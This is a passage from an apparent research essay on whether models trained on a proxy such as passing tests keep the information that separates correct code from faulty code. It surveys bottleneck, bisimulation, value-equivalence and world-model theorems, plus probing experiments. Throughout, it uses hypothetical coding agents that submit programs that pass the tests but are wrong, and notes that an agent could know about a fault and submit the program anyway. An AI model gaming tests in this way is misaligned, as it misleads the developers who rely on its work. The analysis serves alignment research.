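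A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. Sevetlidis trained a small network to classify similar data through a bottleneck, a layer consisting of a single number with random noise added, then froze the representation and trained a new head to forecast probabilities. Where the probabilities varied most, accuracy was still about 75%, but the log loss was 0.516 nats, compared with 0.499 for a network trained to forecast from the full input. A representation that kept only the class would have scored 0.562, so the increase in log loss was about a quarter of what it would have been if only the class had been kept. When Sevetlidis unfroze the representation and trained the whole network on log loss, the loss fell to 0.500. Further training could restore the missing information to the representation because the input still contained it.

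The results on images are less clear-cut. In one set of pictures of simple shapes, a shape's position determined which answer was more probable, and its size affected only how probable that answer was. Probes picked the correct size out of five 43% of the time from an eight-number representation trained to classify, and 49% of the time from one trained on log loss. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the classification network kept some information about size that it didn't need.

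The last experiment used photographs that many people had labelled, so each had a distribution of human answers. Sevetlidis froze a network trained on the majority labels and trained a new head to predict the full distributions. The new head's log loss was 0.936 nats, compared with 0.769 for a network trained on the full distributions from the start. But the network trained on full distributions also predicted the majority label more accurately (76.5% against 70.1%), so merging may not account for the whole gap.

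### A representation that keeps only the test result

Sevetlidis keeps the data fixed and changes the loss. The comparison between proxy and intended objective fits this setting if the answer Y is the pair (T, C), where T is whether a program passes the tests and C is whether it is correct. One loss scores only a guess about T, and another scores only a guess about C. The quotient for T then groups programs by whether they pass, and the quotient for C groups them by whether they are correct.

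Neither of these groupings subdivides the other, because some passing programs are correct and others are wrong, while some wrong programs fail. The result about strictly finer losses therefore does not apply. It rarely will for a proxy and an objective, since two ways of dividing the same inputs into two groups are nested only if they are identical. The more basic theorem still shows that a representation is sufficient for C only if it preserves the quotient for C. A minimal representation for T has only two values, "pass" and "fail", so it does not preserve that quotient and is not sufficient for C.

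To put numbers on this, let 70% of programs pass the tests, let 90% of the passing programs be correct, and let every failing program be wrong. Assume also that the full input determines C. Out of 1,000 programs:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 630 | 70 |
| **Fail** | 0 | 300 |

The probability that a program is correct is 0.63, which gives an entropy H(C) of 0.95 bits. The full input removes all of this uncertainty. If h(x) records only T, the uncertainty that remains is

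H(C | T) = 0.7 × 0.469 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 0.33 bits,

where 0.469 is the entropy of C among the passing programs. The representation therefore keeps 0.62 of the 0.95 bits about C and loses 0.33. The best guess from h(x) is that every passing program is correct, which misjudges 70 programs, or 7%.

All the errors behind the 93% accuracy are among the passing programs, and for them h(x) contains no further information about correctness. An overseer who reads h(x) can only say that each passing program has a 90% chance of being correct. That forecast is well calibrated, because 90% of the programs that receive it are correct, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem. The same thing happened in Sevetlidis's artificial data. Forecasts from the representation that kept only the class were less informative than forecasts from the full input, yet their measured calibration error was slightly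 lower (0.004 against 0.008).

Recording only T loses less information on average as distinguishing inputs become rarer. If one passing program in a thousand is wrong, it loses about 0.008 bits, although the wrong programs are just as hard to pick out. If T and C always agree in training, the two quotients coincide, so a representation that records only T loses nothing and is minimal for both. If the developers then use the model on programs like those in the table, the same representation loses 0.33 bits and misclassifies 7% of them.

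When T and C always agree in training, the inputs that distinguish them have zero probability, and the theorem does not constrain how a sufficient representation treats those inputs. Depending on inductive bias, the representation might group the faulty list program with the correct programs, the wrong ones, or neither.

### A direct pressure to merge

Sufficiency permits a representation to drop the difference between T and C, but some training objectives actively reward dropping it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, propose choosing a representation that minimises

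I(h(X); X) − β I(h(X); Y).

The first term penalizes every bit that the representation keeps about the input. The second rewards every bit it keeps about Y, and β sets the size of the reward. When β is zero, the best choice is to give every input the same representation. As β grows, the best representation keeps more detail about Y. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. Researchers can use the bottleneck's trade-off instead.

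Now let Y be the proxy T, with the numbers from the table. A representation that records only T keeps 0.88 bits about the input, all of them about T. Recording both T and C takes 1.21 bits, but the information about T is still 0.88 bits. The two scores are

T only: 0.88 − 0.88β

T and C: 1.21 − 0.88β.

Recording C raises the score by 0.33 at every value of β, and lower scores are better. The increase equals the information about C that T does not supply. If Y were C and β were above 1, the best representation would record only C and lose the difference between wrong programs that pass and wrong programs that fail.

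What the summary keeps therefore depends on what the designers choose as Y. Tishby and colleagues use the example of recorded speech, where Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity. A summary compressed for the transcript need not keep the speaker's voice, even though the recording contains it.

### States with the same reward and the same future

An agent that acts over many steps cannot merge two states just because they give the same reward now, since they may lead to different rewards later. Bisimulation accounts for these later rewards. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. Any sequence of actions then produces each sequence of rewards with the same probability from either state.

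Exact bisimilarity is too strict for most practical uses, so researchers measure how far two states are from it:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − c) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c W(s₁, s₂, a)].

Here R is the reward, c is a number between 0 and 1, and W is the distance, computed using d, between the distributions of next states after action a. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that the distance between two representations matches a version of d for the agent's current policy.

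If R is the proxy, the intended objective does not appear in this formula. Suppose a coding agent has finished a program and can only submit it. Submitting either the faulty list program or a correct one earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Both terms of d are therefore zero, so training pushes the two representations together. If the agent could still edit the program, the two states would be bisimilar only if every sequence of edits led to the same rewards from both, which is impossible in some tasks.

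An experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates such merging. They trained an agent to drive on a simulated highway, rewarding progress and penalizing steering and the force of collisions. In a plot of the learned representation, camera images with an obstacle on the right lay close together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Zhang and colleagues treat the type of obstacle as irrelevant to the task, and under their reward it is. But people who think hitting an occupied car is worse than hitting a wall would want the agent to represent the difference. The plot shows only that the representations were similar, so a probe might still have distinguished the obstacles.

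Leaving out such detail improved the driving. The agent travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images. Researchers still use bisimulation for this reason. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies it to a world model, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change, to suppress visual features that don't matter for the task.

The theory also predicts which new tasks a representation can support. Zhang and colleagues prove that a bisimulation representation contains the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning everything that influences the reward now or later. In their experiments, a representation learned for walking also worked for standing and running. They expect it not to work for picking up objects, because objects have no effect on the walking reward. A representation learned from a proxy would likewise be expected to omit anything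 that matters to the intended objective but never influences the proxy.

### Models that preserve only value

Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment, which predicts the reward and the next state for each action. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model needs to be accurate only where its errors would change the plan. The planner repeatedly calculates

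E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

the expected reward for an action plus the discounted value v of the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if this calculation gives the same result under both models in every state.

If every v in the set estimates future proxy reward, a model can predict that an edit will produce a correct program but be wrong because the edit will produce a faulty one. This error doesn't change the planner's calculation as long as both programs have the same proxy value and the model predicts the immediate reward correctly. If the set also contained a function that assigned the two programs different values, the model would no longer be equivalent to the true environment.

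Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models. If the environment has finitely many states, the policies cover every action, and there are as many linearly independent functions as states, the only model left is the true environment. A single proxy value function is far from meeting that condition in any environment of realistic size.

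Developers have a good reason to accept the loss of detail. In experiments by Grimm and colleagues, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes it as an advantage that the approach can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games, as applying the same principle.

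### Representations learned without a reward

Training on a reward can merge states whose differences matter for something else. One alternative is to learn the representation before choosing a reward, which researchers do by maximising the mutual information between parts of an agent's experience. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, ask whether the resulting representations are guaranteed to support the best policy for any reward that depends on the state.

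| Objective | What the representation must help predict | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | the next representation, from the current one and the action | yes |
| State-only information | a later representation, from the current one alone | no |
| Inverse information | the action, from the representations before and after it | no |

In *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, a plain-language account of the same work, Rakelly (2022) illustrates the failure of inverse information with a car at a traffic light. An observer can tell whether the car stopped or went by comparing its situation before and after. The colour of the light adds nothing to that inference, so a representation can maximise inverse information while merging red and green, even though it then lacks the information needed to decide whether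 to stop.

Requiring the representation to also predict the current reward does not solve the problem. The reward may be the same at a red light and a green light until the car acts, so merging the two lights does not worsen the prediction.

State-only information fails for a different reason. If the data come from random actions, two states can have the same distribution of next states even though the same action has opposite effects in them. A representation may then merge the two states, leaving the agent unable to tell which action to take. In the small examples that Rakelly and colleagues use as proofs, an agent with the merged representation gets half the best possible return.

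They also tested the objectives in a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained an agent on top of it. The agent doesn't control the fruit, and a decoder could recover the fruit's position from the inverse-information representation only with large errors. In a version where the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit, a decoder using the state-only representation did about as well as chance at telling whether the gripper was open. An agent using that representation could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

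Forward information avoids these failures because a representation that predicts everything predictable about future states also captures what any state-based reward will depend on. This includes the intended objective, if it depends on the state. But the representation must also keep every predictable detail that nobody needs, such as moving objects far from the road.

### Enough to judge but not enough to act

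Merging can cause problems even when the reward is exactly what the designers want. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a compressed description of a goal. Developers often obtain this description by training a value function, which estimates how good a state is for reaching the goal.

In the simplest example, an agent on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The value of its position depends only on its distance from the goal, so a description that records only the distance is enough to estimate the value perfectly. But a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right are the same distance away and require opposite actions. If the two are equally likely, the description lacks the one bit the agent needs to choose between them.

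The general measure of this loss is I(A; G | S, Z), where A is the best action, G is the goal, S is the state and Z is the compressed description. It has the same form as Sevetlidis's cost under log loss, and no policy that receives only S and Z can remove it. Hyeon and colleagues also prove that training the description and the policy together, using log loss on the actions, limits this loss. If the policy's average log loss is within ε of the lowest possible, I(A; G | S, Z) is at most ε.

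The experiments compared the two kinds of description on simulated tasks in which a robot arm rearranges cubes. On the cleaner training data, replacing the value-based description with one learned by the policy raised the success rate from 16% to 41% with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% with four. Given the uncompressed goal, the policy succeeded only 23% of the time with three cubes. Compression therefore helped, as long as it kept the information needed to choose actions.

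### When the merging need not happen

Most of these losses follow only if the representation is minimal or close to it, which training on the proxy does not guarantee. Similarly, Rakelly and colleagues prove only that some representations that maximise an objective are insufficient. For the fruit-catching experiment, they report adding an information bottleneck to select the most compressed representation.

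Whether gradient training compresses without such help is a separate empirical question, but two experiments by Sevetlidis show that the size of the representation can matter. One used artificial data in which a five-level variable affected the probability of an answer but never which answer was more probable. After a network learned to classify the data through a narrow bottleneck, a probe identified the level 20% of the time, no better than guessing. With a wider representation, it did so 31% of the time.

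The other experiment used photographs of 277 species. Sevetlidis took a network pretrained on a large, general image collection and trained it to identify only the biological family. Before this training, a linear probe could identify the species 46% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for guessing. Afterward, the probe was right 43% of the time with a 512-number representation and 32% of the time with a 64-number one. Most of the species information was therefore already in the network before the family training, and without a narrow bottleneck that training removed little of it.

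## When competence requires keeping the distinction

A representation has to keep only the information its tasks require, so one that serves many tasks can drop less than one that serves a single task. Several theorems establish what information an agent must contain, given how well it performs. If that information includes whether code is correct, a capable coding agent cannot have lost the distinction between code that passes the tests and code that is correct.

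### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to a system, where the system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. They call regulation successful when it minimizes the entropy H(Z), so that the outcome varies as little as possible.

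Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators chooses its action as a function of the state. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers the entropy. The best regulators therefore never mix actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. They may still choose randomly between actions with the same outcome, but removing that randomness doesn't change the entropy. The simplest one therefore follows a rule that assigns one action to each state, and they call this rule a model of the system.

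That is much less than the title suggests. Suppose a coding agent receives draft programs, some correct and some faulty, and delivers a final version of each. If it repairs the faulty drafts and leaves the others alone, it always delivers a correct program, so the outcome never varies and H(Z) is zero. H(Z) is also zero if the agent throws every draft away and writes a correct program from scratch. Because "always rewrite" is a function of the draft's state, this agent counts as a model of the drafts even though it doesn't have to read them. An agent that sabotages every correct draft and leaves the faulty ones alone does just as well by this measure, because it always delivers a faulty program.

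Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the original theorem's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". One of his objections is that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state S, so a regulator that merely copied S to its output would count as a model. He first repairs this by giving the regulator only some evidence X about the state. If the aim is to maximise expected utility, the best action depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated the posterior and then forgotten X, though it need not do so internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the corresponding result for minimising entropy and stresses that all these results concern behaviour, not internal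 structure.

Another way to defend the title is to weaken what "having a model" means. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently as it receives new input. But these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop does its job perfectly, and the observer can interpret it as having one belief that never changes, so even complete success at a single task may require almost no information.

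### A summary made before the task is known

Wentworth's main repair changes the problem so that the agent has to store information. The agent first receives an observation X, such as a program and its task description. It keeps a summary M and loses access to X. Then a request Y arrives, which determines what game the agent is playing, meaning how its actions will be scored. The agent chooses its action using only M and Y.

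An agent's strategy is its full set of responses, one for each possible request. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each observation has only one best strategy. If two observations give the same posterior over S, they have the same best strategy, because the payoffs depend on the observation only through S. If two observations give different posteriors, and the best action differs between them for at least one request, their best strategies differ. An agent's strategy depends on the observation only through M, so an optimal agent must have a different M for each of these two observations. If every pair of observations with different posteriors has such a request, M determines the posterior.

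Every optimal summary, whatever its size, contains the posterior, and the smallest contains nothing else. This guarantee that the posterior is kept doesn't require the representation to be minimal or close to it, unlike the losses in the previous section.

Wentworth's condition requires requests varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, the best action differs on at least one request. Three programs that all pass their tests show how demanding this is. Their task descriptions are vague, so even a perfect reader can only put their probabilities of being correct at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Declining always scores 0.

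| Request | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit to the tests? (+1 if it passes, −1 if it fails) | yes | yes | yes |
| Release to users? (+1 if correct, −1 if wrong) | no | yes | yes |
| Release to users? (+1 if correct, −4 if wrong) | no | no | yes |

An agent that only receives the request about the tests can give all three programs the same summary. Adding the release request with the small penalty forces it to separate the 0.2 program from the other two. It must separate all three only when the request with the larger penalty is added as well, because releasing under that penalty has a positive expected reward only if the probability of being correct is above 0.8. Separating more programs would require more penalty sizes.

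The faulty list program is an easier case. Its task description settles what counts as correct, so the posterior probability of correctness is 0 for the faulty program and 1 for a correct one. A single request whose best answer depends on correctness forces an optimal agent to keep the distinction between the two programs, but no number of requests about the original tests would do so.

The agent must also be unable to go back to the program. If it can reread the code when the request arrives, it doesn't need to store anything about correctness in advance. If it knows beforehand which request is coming, it needs to store only what matters for that request.

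### Imperfect agents and rare distinctions

No real agent is optimal, but *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets to prove a version of the result for agents that make mistakes. Suppose an agent must bet on whether an event will happen, and the event's probability is 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way, so on average it wins half the time when it could have won 90% of the time, missing 44% of the wins it could have had.

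More generally, let the two probabilities be at least ½ + γ and at most ½ − γ, and let q be the share of the evaluation in which the agent's memory merges such a pair. The average fraction of achievable success that the agent misses is then at least

q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

An agent that misses less than this cannot have merged that many pairs. The bound is weak when q is small, as it is for proxies that are nearly always right. If one passing program in a thousand is wrong, an agent that bets "correct" on every passing program loses only one bet in a thousand. Nayebi excludes evaluations like this by assuming that each answer is confidently right in a non-negligible share of cases.

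Nayebi also shows what kind of variety is needed to recover probabilities. Even an agent that bets perfectly at even odds reveals only whether each probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bets are all the same but some of the probabilities differ. The remedy is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat this for K evenly spaced chances. The fraction of times the agent prefers the event is an estimate of the event's probability, with an average squared error of at most

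2δ + 1/(4K²),

where δ is the average fraction of achievable success that the agent misses. With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent misses 1% of the achievable success, the limit rises to 0.15. The different penalties in the table do the same job as the lotteries.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Variety can also come from the environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the agent's utility function fixed and change the conditions in which it acts. They ask whether an agent that copes with enough changes must have learned a causal model. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them.

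A shift changes one or more variables in the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value or adding a constant to it. Shifts can also be random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt assume that the best decision depends on the conditions, and that the agent's decision does not influence the environmental variables its utility depends on. The second assumption fits an agent that reviews finished programs better than one that writes them, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that do influence those variables.

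They prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal decisions under every mixture of shifts determine the causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ under every shift, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected.

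The proof looks for mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose a reviewing agent decides whether to submit a program that it cannot read. A program that passes earns 1, a program that fails costs 9, and declining pays 0. A fraction a of programs mishandle negative numbers, and they have no other faults. The tests include negative numbers with probability λ, which the agent knows. Submitting is worth

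(1 − λa) − 9λa = 1 − 10λa,

so the best agent stops submitting when λ exceeds 1/(10a). If it stops at λ = 0.5, then a must be 0.2. Its decisions reveal how often programs have the fault, although nobody asked it.

If the training tests never include negative numbers, the agent needs information about the fault only if it must also perform well when the tests change. If the new tests include negative numbers and the agent can read the program, the best decision for the faulty list program differs from the best decision for a correct one, so the agent must represent the two programs differently when it faces those tests. To perform well on any tests with correct expected answers, an agent would need enough information to determine whether a program is correct.

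But training will not necessarily produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and in that case it cannot adapt to all the shifts either. An agent whose training included no negative numbers may fail when the tests change. That failure is consistent with the theorem, which rules out adapting to every shift without the information.

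### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent fully observes the environment, which has unchanging rules and finitely many states, all reachable from one another.

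A world model here means an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate such an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

An agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have an accurate model. Suppose an edit repairs a certain kind of program 20% of the time. If the agent handles goals of depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the estimate of that rate is within 0.06 of the truth. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, and the margin grows to 0.18. It falls back to 0.06 if the agent achieves δ = 0.9 for goals of depth 1,001.

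The method has the agent choose between aiming for at most r successes in a hundred attempts at the edit and aiming for more than r. Its first action commits it to one of these goals, and a good agent picks the likelier one. As r increases, the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches the typical number of successes, so a switch near 20 means the edit works about 20% of the time. The proof uses only a small set of such goals, so an agent doesn't have to be good at everything for the conclusion to hold.

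In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent did well on average.

This requirement does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose every goal must be met immediately after the first action. Such an agent only needs to choose the action most likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices place no limits on any single transition probability, even when the agent is optimal. A coding model that writes a complete program and is scored at once is short-sighted in this sense, if writing the program counts as one action. It has to favour programs that are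 likely to pass, but the theorem does not imply that it must contain anything more.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for any single non-constant reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. But we can't tell from this amount what the information is about. If the reward is for passing tests, the policy shows the best action for passing them in each state, and none of this information has to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that pass.

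The theorem about many goals covers correctness only if some of the goals involve it. Suppose each state records whether the current program passes the tests and whether it is correct, and some goals require a correct program while others require one that passes but is wrong. A capable agent must then contain estimates of how likely each edit is to produce each kind of program. If all the goals concern test results, an agent can achieve them all as reliably as possible without those estimates.

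*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows this dependence by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the environment. The extension requires δ to be below one half, since an agent that tosses a coin between the two options succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the underlying states. The agent therefore needs the real probabilities to choose between goals, though it may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Test results are observations in this sense, whereas correctness is a property of the underlying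 state.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that it is the objective

It is only partly right to conclude from these theorems that any sufficiently capable system must represent the intended objective. People ask coding agents to find bugs, explain failures, write new tests and predict whether a change will break something. The best response to each request depends on whether a program is correct, so an agent that handles them all well must be able to tell, at least in the cases that affect its score. But knowing whether a program is correct, like knowing its length or speed, is different from knowing that the developers wanted correct programs.

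Two developers could train coding agents on the same tests. One wants programs that work, while the other is looking for gaps in the tests and wants programs that pass whether or not they work. Both give a reward of 1 for passing, so the training data are the same. Each agent may contain complete information about which programs pass and which are correct, but none about which developer trained it.

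The theorems would require that information only if the best action in some task depended on it. Predicting how the developer will react to a program that passes the tests but is wrong is one such task. Models trained on human writing have to make many such predictions, and the theorems apply to facts about what people want just as they apply to facts about code. Developers' intentions also affect which tests they write. Richens and Everitt's result implies that an agent that stayed competent as developers changed their minds and rewrote the tests would need a model of how intentions shape tests. That model would include the intended objective as a cause of the reward, and an agent could use it purely to earn more reward.

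None of the theorems identifies the goal that an agent pursues. Richens and colleagues observe that researchers can work out any one of the environment, the goal and the policy from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues derives the model from a policy and its goals, so the goals must be known at the start. Richens and Everitt likewise take the utility function as given, and they prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function that depends on the same variables. An agent that maximises passing and one that maximises correctness could therefore share a model, and the first could submit the faulty list program even though its model includes the fault.

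Virgo and colleagues describe a goal as a "good set" of states, such as temperatures between 19 and 25 °C for a thermostat. In their theory, whoever designs or observes the regulator chooses this set, so the goal is not a property of the system, and another observer could attribute a different goal to the same mechanism.

The theorems about shifts and goals show that the information is in the agent's whole policy, which covers its responses to every shift or goal it might receive, but not that it is in the representation h(x) computed for a particular request. A coding model might work out that the list program is faulty when someone asks it to look for bugs, but not when someone asks it for a program that passes the tests. Wentworth's theorem applies to a representation formed before the request, but a language model can usually look back at the program's text when the request comes instead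 of relying on that representation.

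## Why good performance does not show what a model has discarded

The theorems about capable agents let us infer what an agent must contain from how well it handles a wide range of requests. Developers usually have less evidence, such as a model's accuracy on one task. Even if they knew the model's output for every possible input, they often couldn't tell what information its representation keeps.

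### Models with the same outputs

Sevetlidis treats this as an identifiability problem. The observer sees the outputs c(h(x)) and wants to know some property of h, such as whether it separates correct programs from faulty ones that pass the tests. Different pairs of representation and head can produce the same outputs, and all the admissible pairs that do so form a fiber. A pair is admissible if it belongs to the class of models under consideration, for instance all networks with a certain architecture. According to the fiber criterion, the outputs determine a property P exactly when, for any two admissible pairs (h, c) and (h′, c′),

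c(h(x)) = c′(h′(x)) for every input x implies P(h) = P(h′).

All the pairs in a fiber produce the same outputs. If they also share the property, an observer can find it by examining any one of them. But if two pairs differ in it, an observer cannot tell from the outputs which pair the model uses. The average loss is even less informative, because models with different outputs can have the same loss.

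Many properties fail this test. Sevetlidis takes any model and any fact q(x) about the input, and defines

h⁺(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c⁺(u, v) = c(u).

The new representation h⁺(x) contains everything in the old representation h(x), plus q(x). The new head c⁺ applies the old head c to h(x) and ignores q(x), so c⁺(h⁺(x)) = c(h(x)) for every input x.

Suppose a model predicts whether programs will pass their tests, and h(x) records only T, whether the program passes. Let q(x) be C, whether the program is correct. The old representation, h(x), is the same for the faulty list program and a correct one, while the new representation, which adds q(x), differs between them. Yet the two models make identical predictions, so they have the same loss on any data, including inputs where T and C differ. A low loss therefore doesn't show whether training erased the distinction or preserved it.

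A model that gives two programs different outputs must represent them differently, but when the outputs are the same, the representations may or may not differ.

Sevetlidis demonstrates the construction on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. A network trained to detect smiles classified 93% of the test photographs correctly. Sevetlidis then appended one of 39 other labels to its representation, such as whether the person wears glasses, and set the head to ignore it. The predictions stayed the same, but a linear probe could now read the label perfectly because the representation contained it.

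The probe's results before the addition are more informative. It scored 0.97 for glasses and 0.68 for big lips, although the smile detector's training had never used either label. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Much of this information may have come from the network's starting weights, which were trained on a large general image collection.

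### Assumptions that settle the question

We can learn more from the outputs if the head is injective, meaning that it never gives two different representations the same output. Equal outputs then imply equal representations, so we can tell from the outputs alone which inputs the model has merged. Sevetlidis gives the example of a transformation such as mirroring a picture, which leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the output unchanged.

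Injectivity of the head is a strong assumption when the output is coarse. If a model can answer only "pass" or "fail", an injective head allows only two representations, so the model can have kept nothing beyond its answer. The assumption is less restrictive if the output is a precise probability.

Other restrictions also exclude some of the pairs in a fiber. A narrow bottleneck may leave no room for unused coordinates, and some architectures guarantee that the representation responds to a transformation in a fixed way. The training procedure can also exclude pairs. If we knew which pair it selects from each fiber, we could determine the representation's properties from the outputs. In practice, we rarely know exactly which pair it selects.

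The remaining option is to measure the representation directly, as researchers have done with probes on models that cheat their tests. This may distinguish two models with the same outputs, within the limits of what probes can detect.

### Similar accuracy on Waterbirds

Sevetlidis also compared models with similar accuracy, some trained ordinarily and others with various constraints, on Waterbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made this dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes, and the model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training pictures, about 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and about 95% of landbirds have land, so a model can do well by recognising the background. The distinguishing inputs are the pictures of birds on the unusual background. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

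All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and Sevetlidis trained ten with each method. For each constrained method, Sevetlidis selected the settings that came closest to the ordinary network in accuracy and loss on validation data. The methods were:

- ordinary training, with no constraint on the representation
- a bottleneck, which passes the representation through a narrow layer
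- a noisy bottleneck, which also penalises the information that gets through
- an invariance penalty, which discourages the representation from changing when someone alters the picture, for instance by cropping it
- contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of pictures with the same label.

| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | Probe accuracy for the background | Effective rank |
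|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Noisy bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Contrastive training | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

The worst group is the one of the four combinations of bird and background that a model performs worst on. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the representation varies. A probe that guessed the background at random would be right half the time.

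Test accuracy differs by little more than one percentage point, while the effective rank ranges from about 2 to 36. No one could have guessed this range from the test accuracies alone. The outputs were not identical, so the study illustrates the fiber criterion but is not a strict instance of it.

Even when the representation had only about two effective directions, the probe could identify the background more than 80% of the time. One likely reason is that the models' answers still depended on the background, as their low accuracy on the worst group suggests. If the output varies with the background, the representation must as well. A method Sevetlidis tried, designed to remove the background from the representation, lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

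Removing some of the background information also did not make the models more reliable. Both bottlenecks had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, but these figures varied by 8 to 12 points between runs, so the ranking is weak evidence of a real difference. A model can keep background information and still classify birds well if its head relies on other features, which is the idea behind retraining only the last layer on Waterbirds.

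### Why language models keep their prompts apart

We can say much more about what the representation keeps in transformers, the class that includes nearly all current language models. A transformer processes a prompt as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and every layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each token. In the usual decoder-only design, this state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The model uses that last state to predict the next token.

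Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under certain assumptions, different prompts give different last-token states with probability one. Take two prompts s and s′, and let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their last-token states r when the model's parameters are θ. A transformer combines smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, which makes D a real-analytic function of θ. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.

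D is not zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the prompts, such as those that make the model copy the first token at which the prompts differ into the last state. The parameters for which the prompts collide therefore have zero volume, so a random starting point has zero probability of being among them. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

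The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it doesn't flatten a region with volume into one without, except on a set of parameters that itself has zero volume.

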